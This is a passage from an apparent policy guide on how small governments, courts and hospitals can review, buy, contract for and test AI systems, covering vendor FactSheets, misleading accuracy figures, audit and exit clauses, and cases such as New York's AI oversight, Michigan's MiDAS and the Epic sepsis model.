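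The council, chief judge or hospital board should give a named person written authority to refuse any AI purchase. In Tempe, Arizona, a 2023 council policy requires every department to work with IT staff on a review of each AI acquisition. In San José, California, the chief privacy officer runs the review. A smaller body could choose its head of IT or a senior clerk, as long as that person does not run the department that wants the system. A department that disagrees should be able to appeal in writing to the body's leadership, so that whoever overrules the reviewer is accountable for the decision.

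**An inventory** can be a spreadsheet with a row for each approved use, showing who is responsible for it, its risk level, when the contract ends and how to switch the system off. Eslami and colleagues suggest recording new systems first, then looking for older ones by checking past contracts and purchases and asking staff what they use. One city made its staff survey anonymous so that people would not feel they were admitting wrongdoing.

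**A check at each renewal.** Before a contract renews, the reviewer asks the vendor what AI it has added and asks the department whether it now uses the system for anything new. Spending can also grow through amendments. *City Contracts* (Wong, Palmer and Wysong, 2026), an audit of purchasing in Berkeley, California, examined service contracts that started below the threshold for formal competition and later exceeded it. Amendments had added an average of $218,026 to each without new competition. The audit was not about AI, but an AI subscription could grow in the same way from a small trial that nobody reviewed. For high-risk systems, a serious complaint or a lawsuit against the vendor should prompt a check before the renewal date.

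Eslami and colleagues do not say how many hours any of this takes. The table gives a rough estimate for an imaginary council whose staff make 60 software requests a year, of which 20 involve AI. Four of those 20 are high-risk.

| Step | Assumed work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Intake form | 60 requests, 10 minutes each | 10 |
| Sorting by risk | 20 AI requests, 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Low-risk decisions | 16 requests, 30 minutes each | 8 |
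| High-risk decisions | 4 requests, 15 hours each | 60 |
| Inventory | 20 new entries, 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Renewal checks | 24 contracts, 30 minutes each | 12 |
| Total | | 100 |

That is about 13 working days a year, plus perhaps 40 hours at the start to find the systems already in use. The 15 hours for a high-risk request are enough to read the vendor's documents, ask questions and write up a decision, but not to test anything.

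The total depends heavily on sorting requests by risk. If the reviewer spent 15 hours on each of the 20 AI requests, the decisions alone would take 300 hours instead of 68. An official who sorted requests this way told Johnson and colleagues that low-risk ones could be approved by the next day, which also gives staff less reason to avoid the review. However, a busy reviewer has a strong incentive to rate too many requests as low-risk.

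### What auditors found in New York

New York City shows what can happen when a government builds much of this procedure without the power to refuse. In 2023 the comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, criticised the city's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. A follow-up from the comptroller's office, published on 27 August 2026, found that the city's technology office had only partially carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The technology office had still not set requirements for approving AI tools or finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. City & State, a New York news outlet, reported that the city still had no complete inventory and carried out risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis".

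NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) counted 35 of 37 planned actions as started or finished. The finished ones included a steering committee, guiding principles and an advisory network, none of which can stop a department from buying something. After two years, a process for reviewing projects, standards for buying AI and a directory of purchased AI tools were all still in progress, even though the city has far more staff than most local governments. The office had tested its draft risk documents on several agency projects, so it may just have needed more time.

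A city law now requires a separate Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to assess agencies' tools and handle public complaints. The city has budgeted six posts for the office but had announced nothing further by the time of the audit. Since 58 agencies take part in the city's yearly report on algorithmic tools, the office would have about one post for every ten agencies, and the agencies will probably have to do most of the reviewing themselves.

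New York State has moved further towards leaving reviews to its agencies. Zou (2026) reported in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that the state's updated guidelines have agencies assess risks largely on their own. The update dropped a rule that would have required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess risks jointly with the state's technology office. The Labor Department uses a job-matching system from Eightfold, which is being sued for allegedly screening applicants illegally. The department had completed a risk assessment but did not say whether it was taking extra precautions because of the lawsuit. When a state senator asked the technology office's director about such risks, the director replied that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk".

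Neither case proves that a compulsory review would have worked better. A small town has fewer people than New York City to review purchases, but one finance officer may see every invoice, which nobody in New York City could do.

### How complete public registers are

An inventory is only useful if the systems are in it. Governments have been publishing registers of their AI for several years, but these tend to have large gaps.

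In New York State's first inventory, 13 of about 100 agencies listed 19 programs between them. Zou found several known systems missing. The motor vehicles department listed two AI tools but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. State contract records showed that the state police use Dataminr, an AI system that monitors for threats, but the police did not appear in the inventory. The inventory also left out chatbots at no fewer than seven county social services departments. The technology office's director told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be".

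Some of these gaps come from the rules. The state left out purely internal tools and let agencies ask to withhold entries for privacy or safety reasons. New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation leaves out any tool that does not help make decisions affecting the public. That definition is sensible for a public list, but a body that used it internally could overlook a notetaker that sends confidential meetings to a vendor. In 2025, the US federal government separately listed ordinary commercial AI products, which are the kind a small body is most likely to have, and recorded only whether each agency used them for certain common tasks.

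Other gaps arise because nobody checks what agencies report. At a council hearing in October 2024, New York City's technology office said it could not independently verify every agency's submission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). Das and colleagues cite a GAO review that found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 federal agency inventories.

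Most governments don't have to publish such a list. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, the lowest score of any indicator in the index. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government but only three had a mandatory register of uses. The EU has a database of high-risk systems, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public cannot see (*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026).

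A longer form does not solve the problem. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that registers with more fields often had many of them blank. Few registers had fields for risks, appeals or outside evaluation. Where two sources covered the same country, their lists of systems only partly overlapped. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examined Canada's federal register, which covers 409 systems. According to Das and colleagues, the register describes in some detail what the systems can do but has little on staff training or how officials use their own judgement.

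This is a reason for a small body to keep a short list and have somebody update it. Each entry should keep the same reference number from year to year. The federal inventories had no lasting identifiers, so Das and colleagues had to match entries by name and description to see what had changed. A small body can also find missing entries cheaply by comparing the list with the contract records, as Zou did. Once a year, the finance officer could go through the software payments and ask about any product that isn't on the list.

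## Getting usable facts from the vendor

When a department wants an AI system, the reviewer usually knows little about it beyond its name and purpose. Most of the other facts have to come from the vendor, and the best time to ask is before the department signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

The table lists what a buyer needs to learn, with answers that a municipality could use. The answers describe an imaginary model that ranks benefit claims by fraud risk.

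| What to find out | A usable answer |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Ranks new claims so that investigators know which to check first. Not designed for stopping payments. |
| Training data | 60,000 claims that investigators in three cities checked between 2021 and 2024. |
| Performance | Tested on 5,000 claims from a fourth city, 100 of them fraudulent. The model flagged 250 claims, including 75 of the fraudulent ones. |
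| Results by group | Flagged 3% of honest claimants born in the country and 7% of those born abroad. |
| Known failures | Flags too many people whose income changes from month to month. |
| Updates | New version twice a year. Customers get the test results 60 days ahead and can stay on the old version. |

An answer can be usable even when it is bad news. This one shows that the model wrongly flags people born abroad more than twice as often as other people, which the municipality would want to know before buying it.

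A performance figure means little unless the vendor also describes the test set (the cases it tried the model on) and the measure it used to score the results. The test cases should not come from the training data, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen and badly on new ones. The buyer also needs to know about updates, because a test result applies only to the version the vendor tested.

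### What vendors write on the AI FactSheet

US local governments can take these questions from the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which the coalition compares to the nutrition facts on food packaging. Its 23 open-ended questions cover everything in the table, including whether customers can stay on an older version. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the FactSheet.

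In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how vendors fill in the FactSheet. They collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some of which were not public. Two researchers scored each one separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. Their rubric, from the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, gives 1 point for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for specifics. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

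Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1 and ten scored 2. A vendor of software for spotting objects in city streets scored 1. It wrote that it had collected its data legally and with "proprietary methods", but did not describe the data. A chatbot vendor scored 2 for disclosing that it trained on pages from its government customers' websites. Even vendors that named the type of data rarely explained which places or people it came from.

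Vendors' answers about performance were no better. On 21 forms the vendor gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. No vendor scored 3, which required the results, the test method, who did the testing and when the vendor would test again. One that scored 2 reported that its office chatbot had reached 79.5% on a measure of correct and relevant answers, against a target of 90%, but did not explain how it had tested this. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test. Some answered the performance question with a sales claim, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report, which a buyer may want to know but which doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

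The researchers scored how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true. These vendors had all chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, so others may well disclose less. But some vendors might tell a serious buyer more in private than on a form that competitors may read.

### Why vendors disclose so little

Many vendors treat the FactSheet as an advertisement. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors must submit a FactSheet to join the coalition, but the coalition mostly checks that the form is complete, so vendors can give vague answers and still join. Some buyers don't want technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city did not care about the programming, only whether the AI solved the problem.

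Vendors also worry that competitors could read whatever they send to a government, because public records laws in the US let people request documents that governments hold. One vendor called its methods "our edge". Competition is a fair reason to keep a product's methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates, because a competitor learns little from the number of honest claimants that a model flagged.

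Other vendors cannot answer because they build on another company's language model and don't know what it was trained on. They can still test the finished product and report the results.

Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation. One vendor, asked about the conditions in which its system performs poorly, replied that this depended entirely on the use. A buyer can respond by describing its own use and asking again. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so a buyer could ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave honest, imperfect answers because it knew the city wasn't trying to catch it out. But the researchers advise local governments not to base a technical evaluation on the FactSheet, and the coalition not to certify products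 based on it alone.

The evidence for dialogue comes from interviews with people already active in the coalition, and nobody has measured whether these conversations produce better facts. A small court also has less future business to offer a vendor than a big city. It can at least write down what the vendor says in a call and ask the vendor to confirm it by email.

### What "90% accuracy" leaves out

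One vendor in the study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose the vendor of a fraud model makes the same claim to a municipality where 20 of every 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A model with 90% accuracy classifies 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly. All three of these models do that:

| | Fraudulent claims caught, out of 20 | Honest claimants flagged, out of 980 | Share of flags that are correct |
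|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Model B | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Model C | 0 | 80 | 0% |

Model C flags 80 honest people and misses every fraudulent claim. The misses barely lower its accuracy because so few claims are fraudulent. As with the sepsis model, flagging nobody would be more accurate, at 98%.

The vendor's choice of test cases can mislead a buyer even when the model is fairly good. Suppose the vendor tested it on 500 fraudulent claims and 500 honest ones, and it classified 90% of each correctly. It flagged 450 fraudulent claims and 50 honest ones, so 90% of its flags were correct. Among the municipality's 1,000 claims, the same model would flag 18 of the 20 fraudulent ones and 98 of the 980 honest ones. It would still be 90% accurate, as the vendor said, but only 18 of its 116 flags, or 16%, would be correct.

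A chatbot's overall accuracy can be misleading in a similar way. If 900 of 1,000 test questions are about opening hours and 100 are about who qualifies for a benefit, a chatbot could get every benefit question wrong and still be 90% accurate.

Someone with no training in statistics can ask the vendor of a fraud model:

1. How many claims did you test it on, and how many of them were fraudulent?
2. How many of the fraudulent claims did it flag?
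3. How many honest claimants did it flag?
4. How did you know which claims were fraudulent?
5. Where did the claims come from, and did you use any of them to train the model?
6. What are the numbers for men and women, for different age groups and for people born abroad?
7. Who ran the test, when, and on which version? Is that the version we would get?

The answers to the first three questions are enough to fill in a table of errors like the one for the sepsis model. The municipality then has to add the rate of fraud among its own claimants, which the vendor doesn't have. The municipality in the earlier example receives 8,000 claims a year and has time to investigate 400. If 2% of its claims are fraudulent, the model that classified 90% of each group correctly would flag 144 fraudulent claims and 784 honest ones. That makes 928 flagged claims, more than twice as many as it can investigate.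 This is only a rough check, because the model's error rates may be different in a new place, but it takes ten minutes and could rule out a bad purchase.

It also helps to decide what result would be acceptable before seeing the vendor's figures. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* suggests that buyers work out what performance is "good enough" for their own use. For example, a municipality might decide to accept no more than three false accusations for each real case of fraud, a limit this model would exceed because it would produce more than five.

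### What English councils have been given

English councils had plenty of written advice, but little of it helped them question vendors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy relevant to councils buying AI, and found 14 terms related to fairness and more than 50 related to benefiting society. Some documents used these terms interchangeably or left them undefined. One advised teams to use only "fair and equitable datasets", which doesn't help an officer find out whether a vendor's dataset is fair. The institute concluded that councils lacked adequate support, including practical help with questioning suppliers or asking for data to test.

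Yet councils cannot legally leave these questions to the vendor. In the Bridges case, about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed to meet its equality duty. The force could not rely on the manufacturer's assessment that the software was fair, even though the manufacturer had not given it access to the training data. The same duty applies to councils, which can put less effort into a low-risk purchase but cannot skip the assessment because they lack time or money.

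After the document review, Machirori and Studman (2024) interviewed 29 people from 19 organisations, including councils, regulators and vendors, and held a workshop with 17 participants for *Spending wisely*. Interviewees said that many council buyers could not interpret the technical information in bids, and that vendors ended up assessing their own products. Some vendors also exaggerated how many councils used their products and how well the products worked, because councils rarely shared their experiences with each other. A buyer can check these claims by phoning the councils concerned. *Spending wisely* recommends a national taskforce that would run for at least three years.

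In April 2025 the Local Government Association, two regulators and London's technology office published *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide that supplies many of the questions councils had lacked. It suggests asking bidders whether false positives and false negatives differ between groups, and whether they can test the product on situations like the council's own. In one example, a council interviews four chatbot vendors. Two cannot answer questions about the equality duty or the diversity of their training data, and a third cannot promise to keep data in the UK. The council rejects all three without needing any statistics. In another example, a vendor reports that 95% of users are satisfied. When the council gets the figures by group, it finds that most of the dissatisfied users are Asian women over 75 who live in multi-generational households.

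The guide helps less with judging the answers. It tells officers to consult any AI specialists the council employs or can reach, but Machirori and Studman describe a shortage of data analysts in the public sector, so a small council may have nobody to ask.

More support for councils is planned. In November 2025 the Local Government Association (2025) invited bids to develop a toolkit to help council officers evaluate AI. Lepper reported in June, in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (2026), that the data protection regulator was about to publish its own guidance. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026), a blog post from the ministry responsible for local government, announced funding for an AI playbook that councils can use to assess their own progress. Machirori argues that lasting change still requires a taskforce, and proposes independent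 advisers for councils with few resources. Advisers would probably help a small district council more than another document would, because they could look at a particular vendor's answers.

### Whether disclosure helps a buyer who cannot interpret it

Many public bodies would struggle to use a vendor's answers, even if they were full and honest. A former employee of the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government, estimated that nine times out of ten, offices lacked the data and tools to evaluate AI. This estimate appears in *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by Google Cloud. The estimate is one person's impression, but it concerns federal offices, which tend to have more expertise than towns do.

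The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has one box for whether the vendor provided a document and another for whether the document is adequate. A clerk can fill in the first box but often not the second, and may treat a complete file as an adequate one. Security certificates can mislead in a similar way, since they do not show whether a model is accurate or biased.

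Disclosure still helps a public body turn down a bad product, because a clerk can see that the counts are missing or that the vendor claims to know of no failures, which is hard to believe of any AI system. It is much weaker evidence for approving a product, because a vendor can choose a flattering test set and a clerk may not notice. For a high-risk system, a small body should use the vendor's answers to narrow the options, then rely on a local test or an outside expert before going ahead.

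Written answers also make outside help cheaper. A statistician at a nearby university might need only an afternoon to read them, provided that no confidentiality agreement stops the buyer from sharing them. In England such an agreement cannot override a council's duties under freedom of information law, although some commercial information may be exempt. The Local Government Association recommends telling bidders this at the start. Writing the answers into the contract would also give the vendor a reason to answer carefully.

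A better form might reduce the need for expertise. The FactSheet lets vendors answer in their own words, so they can choose which measure to report, or report none. If it had separate boxes for the number of cases tested, the number caught and the number wrongly flagged, vendors would find it harder to answer with just "high accuracy", and clerks could compare products more easily. Nobody has tested this on the FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying how vendors respond to New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which specifies how to measure bias.

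## Writing audit access and a way out into the contract

Even a vendor that answered every question before the sale may refuse to answer any afterwards unless the contract requires it to. A public body that wants to check its system in later years therefore has to secure the right to do so in the original contract.

US states seem to devote little of their AI contracts to such rights. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified the provisions of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, such as force majeure clauses. Another 5.3% dealt with transparency (such as audit rights and reporting duties), 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability (such as bias testing).

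Their summary refers to "thousands" of contracts, but their method section describes 3,771 provisions from 215 contracts. The percentages are based on those 215, at most about a fifth of the AI contracts they identified in the three states.

The transparency figure is also less damning than it looks, because the average contract had 17 or 18 provisions and a single excellent audit clause would make up less than 6% of them. An overall share of 5.3% could mean that nearly every contract had one transparency provision, or that a few had several and most had none. The fairness figure is harder to explain away. It amounts to about 90 provisions, so at least 120 of the 215 contracts had no fairness provisions, though some of those contracts may have been for software that makes no decisions about people.

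A count of provisions cannot show how strong they are or whether anyone has used them. For example, a right to inspect the vendor's invoices and a right to test its model could both count as audit rights. Some boilerplate also matters. Kim and Kesari classify indemnification, which settles who pays if a third party sues, as boilerplate. But a procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues about negotiating it with AI vendors, including whether they would cover the city if someone sued it for bias.

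### What each kind of access allows

A contract can promise "access" and still leave the buyer unable to check what it most wants to know.

| Access to | What the buyer gets | Checks this allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A record of each score or answer, with the date, the input and the model version | Counting errors, comparing groups, noticing changes over time | Why the model gave a score |
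| Documents | Test reports, descriptions of the training data, known limitations | Comparing the vendor's test population with the buyer's own, finding gaps in the testing | Whether the documents are accurate |
| The model | A way to run chosen cases through it, or its code and settings | Changing one detail of a case to see if the score moves; with the code, tracing how the model produces a score | How staff use the scores |

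Outputs are usually the most useful to a small body, because it can compare them with what it already knows happened to its own patients or claimants. The municipality with 8,000 benefit claims a year should ask for the scores of all of them, not only the 400 its investigators check. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the model ranks one group higher than another. Even with every score, it would have to investigate some low-ranked claims to find out how much fraud the model misses.

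Documents matter most when someone asks for an explanation. Kim and Kesari mention that Arkansas could not explain the details of a model it used to determine benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying that it was the vendor's trade secret. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) include an optional clause that requires the supplier to provide the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output, and allows the buyer to pass that information on to the person affected.

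Vendors are likely to resist giving access to the model, but the buyer may not need the code. A buyer that can't get the code should still ask for a test account, which a caseworker could use to enter the same invented claim twice, changing only the country of birth, and see whether the score changes. This test requires little expertise, whereas reading the code requires a specialist.

### Clauses for a benefits model

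The municipality's contract should require the vendor to log every score and hand over the logs on request in a file that ordinary software can open, since the EU Act gives the municipality no right to copies. The Commission's model clauses require the vendor to keep the logs it controls and supply them when the contract ends, but real-time access during the contract is optional. A buyer that deletes the optional sentence could spend years arguing about whether it may see the logs during the contract.

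**Testing and publishing.** The contract should let the municipality test the model, either itself or through an outside auditor, and publish the results so that other towns can learn from them. Publishing need not expose the vendor's methods. *Procurement language generator*, a guide to contract wording, suggests that the auditor sign a confidentiality agreement that protects trade secrets.

**Model changes.** The Commission's clauses require new documentation at least with every substantial modification, but routine retraining might not count as one. The municipality should ask the vendor for notice of any change that could alter scores, along with test results. If the vendor builds on another company's model, as Learned Hand does for its court drafting tool, the clause should cover changes to that model too.

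A clause that the US General Services Administration proposed in March 2026 for federal AI purchases is stricter on this point, and a town could borrow parts of it. According to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, vendors would have to give advance notice of material changes and provide access to successor models. Other parts, such as a requirement to use only "American AI Systems", have little to do with oversight.

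**Incidents.** The same draft would require vendors to report security incidents within 72 hours and then send daily updates. But a fraud model can do serious harm without a security breach. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) counts routinely inaccurate outputs as an AI incident, alongside leaks of confidential information, and a contract should do the same. It should also require the vendor to pass on faults that other customers report, because a small town may have too few cases to discover them itself.

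**A performance floor** is the result below which the vendor owes a remedy. The municipality's limit of three false accusations for each real case of fraud means that at least 25 of every 100 investigated claims should turn out to be fraudulent. Writing that figure into the contract and checking it each quarter would be a mistake, because a model that exactly met the standard would fall short by chance in almost half of all quarters.

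If the remedy applied only below 17 fraudulent claims a quarter, a model that met the standard would trigger it in about one quarter in fifty, but a model that had slipped to 20 in 100 would go undetected in about four quarters in five. Counting over a full year works better, although small numbers still limit what a floor can enforce, however it is worded. With 400 investigations and a trigger of fewer than 83 fraudulent claims, the risk of a false alarm would be about the same, and the municipality would catch that slip about three times in five.

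The vendor may object that it doesn't control how much fraud there is. If fraud becomes rarer, fewer of the investigated claims will be fraudulent even though the model hasn't changed. The objection is fair, so the contract can start with a joint review of the cause. If the model is at fault, the vendor could have 30 days to correct it before it owes a fee reduction and, if the problem continues, faces termination.

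**Data.** The municipality should own all the data it supplies or its staff add, including the investigators' findings on which claims were fraudulent. Those findings are probably the most valuable data, because a rival vendor would need them to test or train a replacement. Under the Commission's clauses, the buyer owns data created under the contract, including labels and annotations. The supplier may use that data for other purposes only if an annex allows it. The GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would forbid vendors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers.

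**Suspension.** The EU Act requires a buyer to stop using a high-risk system that may present a risk, so the municipality should be able to suspend the ranking without breaching the contract or paying for the weeks when it cannot use the ranking. A hospital needs the right to switch off the alert while keeping the rest of its records system. MeriTalk reported that under the federal draft, the government could suspend a tool that fails the requirements until the vendor fixes it, and vendors might have to pay for decommissioning.

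**Exit help.** The UK government's *Buyer Guidance* (2025) for one of its model contracts deals separately with exit charges, support during the transition and help in running the next competition. The buyer needs to agree the price of this help at the start, since a vendor that has just lost a customer has little reason to offer a good rate. The Open Contracting Partnership also recommends transition support, as well as short contracts and a 60- to 90-day termination clause.

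Few small buyers will get all of this. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and suggests that buyers of off-the-shelf products compare the vendor's standard terms with their own requirements. A court spending $10,000 on a drafting tool might press hardest for its logs, notice of changes and the right to leave, because an honest vendor can easily provide them.

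An employee who accepts a vendor's terms with a click may get none of these protections. GovEx's *Data Ownership and Usage Terms for Government Contracts* offers sample wording but warns that this wording cannot override a cloud platform's terms unless both sides make a separate written agreement. For a free pilot, the reviewer should get at least a signed one-page letter about data.

### Two templates

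A small body doesn't have to draft these clauses from scratch. The GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement is an addendum that a US agency can attach to its request for proposals and then to the contract. The coalition's 2024 guide describes ten provisions, including ones on performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. *Government AI Coalition* (Gehami, Doty and Jacquez, 2024), a presentation to members, shows a slightly earlier draft that also had headings for notice, explainability and ongoing monitoring. The coalition has since issued an updated agreement (GovAI Coalition, 2025), which buyers should start from.

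When the buyer attaches the terms to the request for proposals, vendors know what they are bidding for, and the buyer can compare them on whether they accept the terms. The agreement also requires the vendor to submit an AI FactSheet and keep it up to date, but the answers are often vague, which makes the FactSheet less useful.

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a high-risk version, dated February 2025, a light version for other systems, and a commentary. The clauses are a schedule to attach to a longer contract. The high-risk version lets the buyer audit once a calendar year and whenever there is a substantial modification, and the buyer may appoint an independent auditor. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the supplier must fix it by a reasonable deadline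 that the buyer sets, or it is in default.

Other parts are nearly empty. The annex on accuracy contains only one instruction, "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, argues that only a few highly skilled buyers could fill in such annexes well, and those buyers would hardly need the template. Everyone else would refer to technical standards or let vendors propose the content, which would make the buyer a "rule-taker". Sanchez-Graells also warns that buyers and governments may think the clauses have dealt with the problem.

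This criticism is convincing for the clauses on accuracy, because a town without a statistician may well accept whatever number the vendor suggests, but less so for those on auditing, logs and data, which a buyer can copy without knowing any statistics.

The light version is the weaker starting point because in 2023 it had no default terms on corrective action or auditing, according to Sanchez-Graells, who found that the 2025 update changed little. A municipality buying a chatbot for residents could copy the audit clause from the high-risk version. The clauses are a working document without official status, and they predate the July 2026 amendments to the Act, so a lawyer should check the cross-references.

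A US town would probably do best to start with the coalition's addendum and compare its audit provision with the EU's. Much of the rest of the EU text is written for vendors that have to comply with the AI Act. Neither template can supply the performance floor, because that depends on how the town will use the system.

### What it costs to leave

The right to end a contract is worth little if ending it costs too much. Suppose the municipality will need a fraud model for five more years, and replacing its current one would cost $500,000. The vendor can then charge up to $100,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the municipality would save money by leaving. It could instead match the rival's price and provide a service worth up to $100,000 a year less, for example by ignoring complaints about false accusations.

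Exit terms reduce this power by lowering the cost of leaving. Suppose moving the data costs $200,000, running both systems during the changeover $150,000, retraining staff $100,000 and holding a new competition $50,000. If the contract guarantees a usable export and help with the transition, the first two items might fall from $350,000 to $150,000. The vendor could then overcharge by only $60,000 a year, so the municipality gains even if it never leaves. But if the contract makes it pay the remaining years' fees when it leaves early, leaving costs that much more.

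The contract has to define "usable" specifically. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the US federal memorandum on buying AI, defines interoperability as the ability of systems to exchange information and use it. If a vendor returned 8,000 claims as scanned pages, the buyer would have the data, but a rival's system could do little with it. The Commission's clauses let the buyer choose a common file format. A buyer could ask for a sample export in the first year, while it still has time to raise problems.

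Michigan's unemployment agency shows how expensive a bad system can be and how long it can stay in use. In 2013 the agency hired Fast Enterprises to design and run MiDAS, which included automated fraud detection. Kim and Kesari value the contract at $47 million in one place and $52 million in another. Between 2013 and 2015 MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud; they give the number as both more than 34,000 and 40,000. By their account, the state replaced MiDAS only in 2022, with a Deloitte system projected to cost about $78 million over ten years. A class action over the accusations ended in a $20 million settlement.

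The delay is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it, since the state may have had good reasons to keep the parts of MiDAS that worked. Kim and Kesari mainly object that neither contract included meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits, so the state repeated the omission after seeing the damage. They add that governments often respond to a failed AI system by signing a longer contract with a more established vendor.

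Kim and Kesari found an average contract length of seven years in a dataset drawn from *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), a survey of state AI contracts by the US privacy organisation EPIC. They recommend shorter terms, with renewal only after the system has passed a test. But a small town may struggle to run a new competition every two years, and a vendor may charge more for a short commitment. A longer contract that the town can end each year without a fee would give it most of the protection of a shorter one.

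### Signing a contract that another body negotiated

Many small buyers never negotiate terms. More than four out of five contracts in EPIC's dataset came through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can join. Kim and Kesari acknowledge that this saves work and can increase bargaining power, but they worry that everyone who joins will lack any term the lead state leaves out. Utah started many of these agreements, so an omission there can spread across the country.

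Whether a buyer loses from this depends on what it could have obtained alone. A large city that joins a weak contract may give up audit rights it could have won. A court with three judges would probably have got the vendor's standard terms, so even a mediocre state contract may be an improvement. The greatest loss is to the buyers as a group, because the lead state could have protected dozens of them with an afternoon's work on an audit clause.

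Before joining, the court can still check the contract for clauses on logs, changes, data and exit, and ask the vendor to sign an addendum that fills the gaps. The vendor may refuse, but asking takes little effort, and the court would learn something from a refusal about how the vendor will behave later. The GovAI Coalition keeps a collection of more than 50 AI contracts, which is available through Pavilion. Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* presents the collection as a way to save time for buyers looking for a contract to join and for those preparing their own solicitation. The second use may be more valuable for oversight, because a buyer can point to a clause that the same vendor has already accepted elsewhere, which makes it harder for the vendor to call the clause impossible.

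### A right to audit without money for an audit

Under the Commission's clauses, the buyer pays for any auditor it hires, whatever the audit finds. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for the supplier's own costs, unless the audit finds a breach. A town that cannot afford this may never use its right to audit, and the supplier can probably guess that.

Making the vendor pay the auditor would spare the buyer the expense but give the auditor a conflict of interest, so *Procurement language generator* recommends that the buyer pay. As a compromise, the buyer could choose the auditor and the vendor could reimburse the cost if the audit finds a serious breach. The buyer would still need the money up front, and would not get it back if the audit found no serious breach. It should at least ask for a cap on the vendor's fee.

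The right is worth having anyway, partly because a small body can use some of it without hiring anyone. The Commission's clauses oblige the supplier to provide, on request, all the information needed to show that it complies, and a clerk can send that request. The buyer's own records are enough to reveal many of the worst failures. Kim and Kesari put MiDAS's "false-positive rate" at 93%, which probably means that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. At that rate, a Michigan official who rechecked 20 findings by hand, without seeing the code, could have expected 18 or 19 of them to be wrong.

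An audit right can also influence a vendor even if most customers never use it. If 50 towns use the same product and each independently has a 2% chance of auditing it in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. That matters to the vendor only if the town that does the audit can publish the result, because otherwise the other 49 may never hear of it.

The wording should therefore allow audits on the town's behalf by others, such as a university, a state auditor or another public body that uses the same system. The Commission's clauses already cover audits "by or on behalf of" the buyer. A town whose contract limits audits to its own employees may have to turn away an expert who offers to work for free.

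## Testing the system on local data

A right to test a system helps a public body only if it runs the tests. It can evaluate the system locally without the vendor's code, but it has to find out what happened to its own patients, defendants or claimants, and it needs enough cases to draw conclusions.

### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerts was correct. Of the 843 cases it caught, 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so the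 alerts could have improved treatment for at most 7% of the patients with sepsis.

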